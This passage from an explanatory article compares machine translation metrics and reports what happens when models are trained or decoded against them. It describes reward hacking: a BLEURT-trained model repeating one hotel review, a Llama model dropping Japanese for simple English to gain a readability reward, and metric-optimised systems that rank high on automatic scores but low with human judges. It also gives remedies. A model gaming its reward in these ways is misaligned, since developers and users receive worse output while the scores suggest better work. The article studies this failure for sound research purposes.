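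The case for BLEU in particular is weaker because chrF is just as reproducible, also needs no training data, and takes nearly as little compute. chrF also agreed with judges slightly better than BLEU in four of the five WMT rows above. BLEU's main remaining advantage over chrF is that older papers report it.

### Where learned metrics fail

Learned metrics are least reliable on material unlike their training data. Lavie and colleagues note that trained metrics do worse in unfamiliar domains and tend to give lower scores to translations into low-resource languages, those with little available text. They can also fail to detect a total failure, such as when some systems in 2025 wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet although the task required Cyrillic, or produced a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri.

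Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified translations that a human judge had rated below 10 out of 100. They scored each metric by F1, which combines the share of these translations that the metric flagged with the share of flagged translations that the judge had in fact rated below 10.

| Judge | Serbian | Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|
| A second human | 86% | 78% |
| Claude 4 | 73% | 61% |
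| MetricX-25 | 49% | 37% |
| COMET-22 | 42% | 30% |
| BLEU | 18% | 39% |

No automatic method in the table matched the second human. BLEU beat both trained metrics on Bhojpuri but was worst on Serbian, so it is not a dependable safeguard either. Other tests in the same competition showed that automatic metrics could give good scores to fluent but irrelevant text and had a systematic gender bias.

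Wrong names and numbers are a different problem because they can occur in familiar text. People use "Monday" and "Tuesday" in almost the same way, so the two words get similar vectors. Suppose the reference is "the meeting is on Monday" and the candidate has "Tuesday" instead. If the two days have a similarity of 0.9 and the other words match perfectly, BERTScore gives 0.98. BLEU gives 0.67, the same score it would give if a harmless synonym replaced "Monday". A metric trained on ratings can learn that such details matter, but only if its training data contain enough of these errors. Even after training to detect serious errors, very small language models, with 0.6 billion parameters, miss many wrong names and numbers.

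Single segments remain difficult for all these methods. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that MetricX, COMETKiwi and xCOMET agreed with human preferences on only 56–58% of pairs of segment translations from the 2025 competition. xCOMET also marked 9.4 times as many errors as a human annotator and labelled errors that people considered minor as major or critical. The number of these marks, which look like an explanation of the score, had a correlation of only −0.14 with human ratings, against −0.69 for the number of errors marked by people.

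People find such comparisons hard too. In the Hunyuan team's test, the annotators agreed with an expert-revised standard on 54.7% of pairs on average, and TransRubric agreed with it on 59.9%. The standard was based on the annotators' own scores, which should have favoured them. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that, on some tasks, language models agreed with human annotators as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Agreement varied greatly between languages, kinds of text and rating schemes, and was often low.

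A bigger model is not always a better judge of translations. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compared COMETKiwi, which has 550 million parameters, with GPT-4o on difficult pairs of translations. The percentages are how often each model chose the translation that people had rated higher.

| Direction | COMETKiwi | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 86% | 80% |
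| English–German | 68% | 61% |
| Chinese–English | 59% | 77% |
| German–English | 59% | 71% |

Gehrmann emphasised the small metric's success on Chinese and German text. But it lost by a larger margin on English output, and its average was four points lower. On a different task, judging whether an article supported a summary, a metric trained for that purpose had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgments, while the language models reached at most 0.50.

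The version of a learned metric also matters. "COMET" can mean any of several models, and in the 2026 results COMET-22, xCOMET and COMETKiwi had overall scores of 0.736, 0.681 and 0.575. The choice of model can matter even more for language-model judges. With the same prompt in 2025, GPT-4.1 had a system-level score of 0.849 and Mistral 7B had 0.527, close to the 0.509 of the control that was given no translation.

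Even careful papers can disagree about which model they tested. Lavie and colleagues list GPT-4.1 mini as the model behind GEMBA V2, a well-known judging method, while *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* gives GPT-4.1 as the original configuration. SacreBLEU's signature solved a similar problem for BLEU, but a signature cannot make a score reproducible if a company withdraws the model that produced it.

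## Are learned metrics safer to optimise than BLEU?

Learned metrics are more useful to optimise than BLEU, but they aren't safer. Lightly optimising a good model for a learned metric can produce translations that people clearly prefer, but heavier optimisation can fail completely. One model trained on BLEURT translated hundreds of unrelated sentences as the same hotel review. BLEU can be exploited too, but training on it usually changes a good translation model very little.

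### Choosing translations with a metric

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding shows what a metric favours without any training. A translation program normally searches for the output to which the model gives the highest probability. In MBR decoding, it samples many translations instead, scores each one against the others as if they were references, and outputs the one with the highest average:

average score of h = (1/N) × Σ u(h, y)

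Here h is one of the N sampled translations, the sum runs over all samples y, and u is the metric.

Suppose a model samples three translations of the medicine leaflet. With add-one smoothed BLEU as the metric, their average scores against the other two are:

| Sampled translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| "the patient must take the tablets with milk" | 0.43 |
| "the patient must not take the tablets with milk" | 0.42 |
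| "patients should not swallow these pills with milk" | 0.19 |

BLEU selects the dangerous sentence, although the other two samples both forbid the milk.

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, compared several metrics in this role. They drew 1,000 samples for each sentence of a 2021 news test set, and professional translators marked the errors in the chosen translations under the MQM scheme. These are the English–German results, where a lower error score is better:

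| How the translation was chosen | BLEU | BLEURT | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 34.3 | 71.6 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 71.4 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi-1 | 34.2 | 71.6 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 25.4 | 79.0 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | 0.39 |

BLEURT lowered the error score significantly, by 18%, while the smaller gain with BLEU was not significant. Major terminology errors fell from 151 to 98. BLEURT also did best for German–English, but the differences there were not significant.

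However, the BLEURT scores are misleading, because choosing translations with BLEURT raised the metric far more than the quality. The chosen translations scored higher on BLEURT than the human translation did, but their error score was four times as high.

The method also depends on a good translation model. When Freitag and colleagues repeated the test with a model a quarter of the size, MBR decoding raised BLEURT from 69.7 to 70.5, but professional ratings fell from 4.31 to 3.55 out of 6. With the larger model, the ratings had risen from 4.47 to 4.67.

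Metrics that use no reference did worse still. They need only the source and one candidate, so the program can pick the highest-scoring sample. Professionals rated the translations picked with two such versions of COMET at 4.05 and 3.44, below the 4.47 for ordinary search. Some of these translations were unrelated to the source. MBR decoding partly protects against this, because an unrelated translation resembles few of the other samples.

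### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used the method to look for errors that COMET overlooks. They drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 sentences in both directions between English and German. For a source sentence about a musician leaving a band in 1970, the translation chosen with COMET had the year as 1980. In several such cases, most of the samples had the right number or name.

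They then checked the numbers in all the chosen translations and counted the real errors:

| Metric used for MBR decoding | Numbers translated wrongly |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

The 2021 version had learned from MQM ratings, so more careful human ratings did not remove the weakness.

Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to correct translations, such as replacing one digit or one letter, and measured how far the 2020 version's score fell. The average drop was 0.04 for a changed number, 0.07 for a changed name and 0.23 for a changed ordinary noun. The order was the same when they compared the altered texts with human translations instead of samples, so poor samples were not the only cause. BLEU and chrF++ penalised changed numbers and names more than changed nouns, probably because the samples mostly agree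 on a date or a name but use different nouns, so a wrong date loses more matches.

Retraining COMET helped only partly. The researchers added about 61,000 examples with deliberately altered numbers and names, and lowered ratings, to its 640,000 training examples. Translations chosen with the retrained COMET had fewer wrong numbers than before, but still more than those chosen with BLEU. The researchers suspected that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers in very similar ways, which later training may not easily undo.

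The most probable translations had fewer of these errors than any of the MBR translations. COMET's weakness may therefore do little harm when researchers score ordinary output, but much more when a program searches samples for a high COMET score.

### Training on BLEURT

Training can change what a model produces, while MBR decoding can only choose from what the model already produces. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* applied minimum risk training, with one metric at a time, to translation models that had finished next-word training. The experiments covered both directions between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish.

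For English–German, training on BLEU never improved on the starting model, which had already been selected using BLEU. Training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score by 15%, while BLEU fell to zero and COMET became negative. More than a third of the 3,003 test sentences received one of two almost identical translations, both praising a hotel's location and helpful staff in clumsy German. This text scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

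The training data contained many hotel reviews, which probably made such sentences easy for the model to produce. BLEURT's high scores then reinforced them. The researchers kept the version of the model with the highest BLEURT score, as a developer might, which favoured the broken model.

Training on BLEURT was stable, however, for all three directions into English. The test by Shu and colleagues that found BLEU and BLEURT rewards about equally good covered only translation into English. Training on COMET didn't collapse in any direction, but it always lowered BLEU. For English–German, COMET rose by 13% and BLEU fell by 15%. Without human ratings, it's unclear how much of that change came from better wording and how much from exploiting COMET.

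Two remedies stopped the hotel reviews. One combined the BLEURT reward with ordinary next-word training, weighting the two roughly equally. The other added a second metric, either BERTScore or COMET. A text has to score well on both metrics to get a high combined score, and the hotel review scored well only on BLEURT.

### When two rewards conflict

Adding a second reward can also cause reward hacking. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, used GRPO to train three small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of BLEURT and a readability score for Japanese. One model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese at all. It answered in simple English, as in this example:

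| Output | Readability | BLEURT | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple English | 0.99 | 0.57 | 1.56 |
| Japanese translation | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1.09 |

BLEURT did give the Japanese text a higher score, but the difference was too small to outweigh the readability score. BLEU would give an English sentence almost no credit against a Japanese reference.

The imbalance arises because GRPO adds the rewards together before dividing by the standard deviation of the total, so the reward that varies more within a group has more influence. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 1/√26 and 5/√26, or 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the first reward.

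Ichihara and colleagues corrected this by standardising each reward separately within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71. GPT-4o-mini compared the results with the original models' translations, judging accuracy and readability together:

| Model | Wins with ordinary GRPO | Wins with separate standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 66.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen | 53.0% | 88.8% |
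| Llama | 35.6% | 68.8% |

Any sum of rewards can have this problem, including Feng and colleagues' sum of BLEU and COMETKiwi. Standardising the rewards separately gives each a similar influence, but it can't correct an error that both share.

### Rewards without references

Many languages have few human translations to serve as references, so BLEU is not an option for training on ordinary text. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, studied what happens when developers use reference-free metrics instead. One of their examples is an English sentence about safety in gymnastics that a model was supposed to translate into Chinese. A Korean translation got 97.9 out of 100 from xCOMET. MetricX, which they put on a scale from −25 to 0, gave these scores:

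| Output | MetricX |
|---|---|
| Chinese, with an invented clause about not worrying | −2.05 |
| Korean | −2.36 |
| The Chinese translation written twice | −2.91 |
| An English paraphrase | −3.08 |

All four are close to the best possible score. When the researchers trained models on such metrics, the models learned to repeat the source sentence in some language directions.

Another test suggests that not every reference-free metric rewards copying. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), COMETKiwi gave human translations an average score of 0.55 and copied source texts 0.23. A text whose first half was copied and second half translated scored 0.38, the same as half a translation on its own. But these were fixed examples, and a model in training can find other outputs that score better.

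Liu and colleagues patched the faults they had found by adding two checks to the MetricX reward. A language detector gives any output in the wrong language the minimum reward of −25. For the rest, a program pairs words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation and computes:

precision = paired words / words in the translation

recall = paired words / words in the source

Invented text lowers precision and omissions lower recall. The program multiplies the harmonic mean of the two by 20 and adds it to the MetricX score. The researchers used this reward with GRPO to train three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They reported a large improvement over LLaMAX, a strong open model, across 1,414 language directions. They measured the results with spBLEU and Gemini 3 Flash as well as MetricX, so the evidence doesn't rest only on the metric they optimised.

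The checks target known faults and may barely penalise others. If a translation of a nine-word sentence omits only "not", and all the other words pair up, precision is 1 and recall is 8/9. The reward loses 1.2 of its 20 points for word pairing, so MetricX still has to detect the reversed meaning.

### Metric interference

Once a metric has influenced a system's output, its scores for that system are no longer a fair measure. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. It can happen when the metric is used to choose among outputs, train the system, or select the training data.

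They used MBR decoding with 20 samples per sentence to measure the effect on a strong English–Chinese model:

| How the translation was chosen | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 44.5 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 81.2 |
| MBR with BLEU | 44.3 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 81.1 |
| MBR with COMET | 40.2 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 39.1 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 81.7 |

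Choosing with BLEU changed almost nothing, while choosing with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.2 points. People would normally agree with a lead of that size more than 90% of the time, but that estimate comes from systems that had not been optimised on the metric. In a separate comparison with human scores, Pombal and colleagues found that COMET overrated a system that used COMET for MBR decoding.

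The usual precaution is to evaluate with a different learned metric, but this often fails because learned metrics have similar training data and designs. At WMT in 2024, a system that used COMET for MBR decoding came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, which used MetricX and COMETKiwi rather than COMET, but it did not do so in the human ranking. Judges based on language models have the same problem. Pombal and colleagues found that choosing translations with either of two such judges raised that judge's scores but lowered COMET and chrF scores.

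Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters in the 2025 competition, is an even clearer case. It was trained with GRPO on xCOMET and on grades from a language model. It came first in the automatic ranking in every language pair but one. Human judges often placed it much lower, as these rankings for translation from English show. The judges' ranking includes human translations, and a range means the differences were not significant.

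| Target language | Rank by metrics | Rank by people |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1 | 1–3 |
| Czech | 1 | 2 |
| Chinese | 1 | 2–4 |
| Estonian | 1 | 5–6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 |

For Egyptian Arabic, people gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 points out of 100 and GPT-4.1 77.0. Training on metrics may not explain the whole gap, because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that reference-free metrics are likely to miss. The training also didn't make the system bad overall, since people ranked it first in ten language pairs among the systems that met the competition's limits on size and training data.

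The organisers had tried to prevent such a result by averaging several learned metrics and two language-model judges. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* acknowledged that the learned metrics' scores were often highly correlated and that some teams had used the same judging method as a reward.

### Which kind of target carries more risk?

BLEU limits how far a model can exploit it because a translation scores only by matching words in its own reference. A stock sentence can't match thousands of different references, and text in the wrong language matches almost none. Some of BLEU's faults are also easy to spot, such as its bias towards short output, which MBR decoding with BLEU can inherit. But a translation that drops "not" looks normal, and the literal style that Feng and colleagues observed is hard to notice without comparing systems.

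Gehrmann views learned metrics more favourably, arguing that rewarding models for matching words led them to write text that wasn't fluent, and that rewarding them for meaning greatly reduced this problem. That is plausible for older models, but the translation experiments don't show that BLEU training generally makes text less fluent.

Learned metrics don't depend on exact word matches, which makes them both more useful and more dangerous than BLEU. BLEURT can reward a good translation that shares few words with the reference, which explains its success in MBR decoding, but it can also reward a hotel review that shares none. Researchers discovered the hotel reviews only by training a model with BLEURT as the reward, whereas a developer can work out many of BLEU's loopholes from its formula.

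### Which remedies work?

Combining BLEU with a learned metric is a sensible default when references are available, because the hotel review or an answer in the wrong language would score near zero on BLEU. Feng and colleagues' mixed reward did well on both kinds of metric, and predicted BLEU had a similar role in RIVAL. Combining several learned metrics also helps. According to Pombal and colleagues, *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) found that using several metrics for MBR decoding agreed better with human judgement than using one. But combining metrics doesn't correct a weakness they all share.

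Keeping one metric out of training for later evaluation is not fully reliable. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing the 2024 system that used COMET for MBR decoding with the other systems in 11 language pairs. They used soft pairwise accuracy to measure agreement with human judges, first across all comparisons and then only across those with leading language models.

| Metric used for evaluation | All comparisons | Leading models |
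|---|---|---|
| COMET (used for MBR decoding) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| Corrected COMET | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The other learned metrics were no better than COMET, and chrF was much worse. MBR decoding with COMET leads to less common wording, so BLEU or chrF can fall without the output getting worse, though a fall is still a reason to read the output.

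The corrected score in the last row is an estimate of the COMET score that the optimised system should have received. It comes from a model trained to predict COMET scores from other metrics, using translations that COMET had not influenced. The gain over plain COMET was tiny, although a version that used more systems and only reference-based metrics reached 0.866 over all comparisons.

Before anyone rates the output, a program can catch some failures with simple checks, such as comparing numbers with the source, detecting the language and counting repeated sentences. These checks don't depend on the metric used for training, but they can't be used to judge whether a fluent translation has the right meaning. A developer still needs people to compare translations from the models before and after training, without knowing which model produced which translation.

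This takes less time than one might expect. Based on the times Kocmi and colleagues reported, rating one system for one language pair took between about 2.5 hours of annotators' time for English–Ukrainian and 12 hours for English–Italian. But the ratings can be noisy. Different annotators' scores had a correlation of only 0.23 for English–Chinese, so a check of this size may miss a small difference between two good models, though a few dozen sentences would be enough to reveal the hotel reviews.
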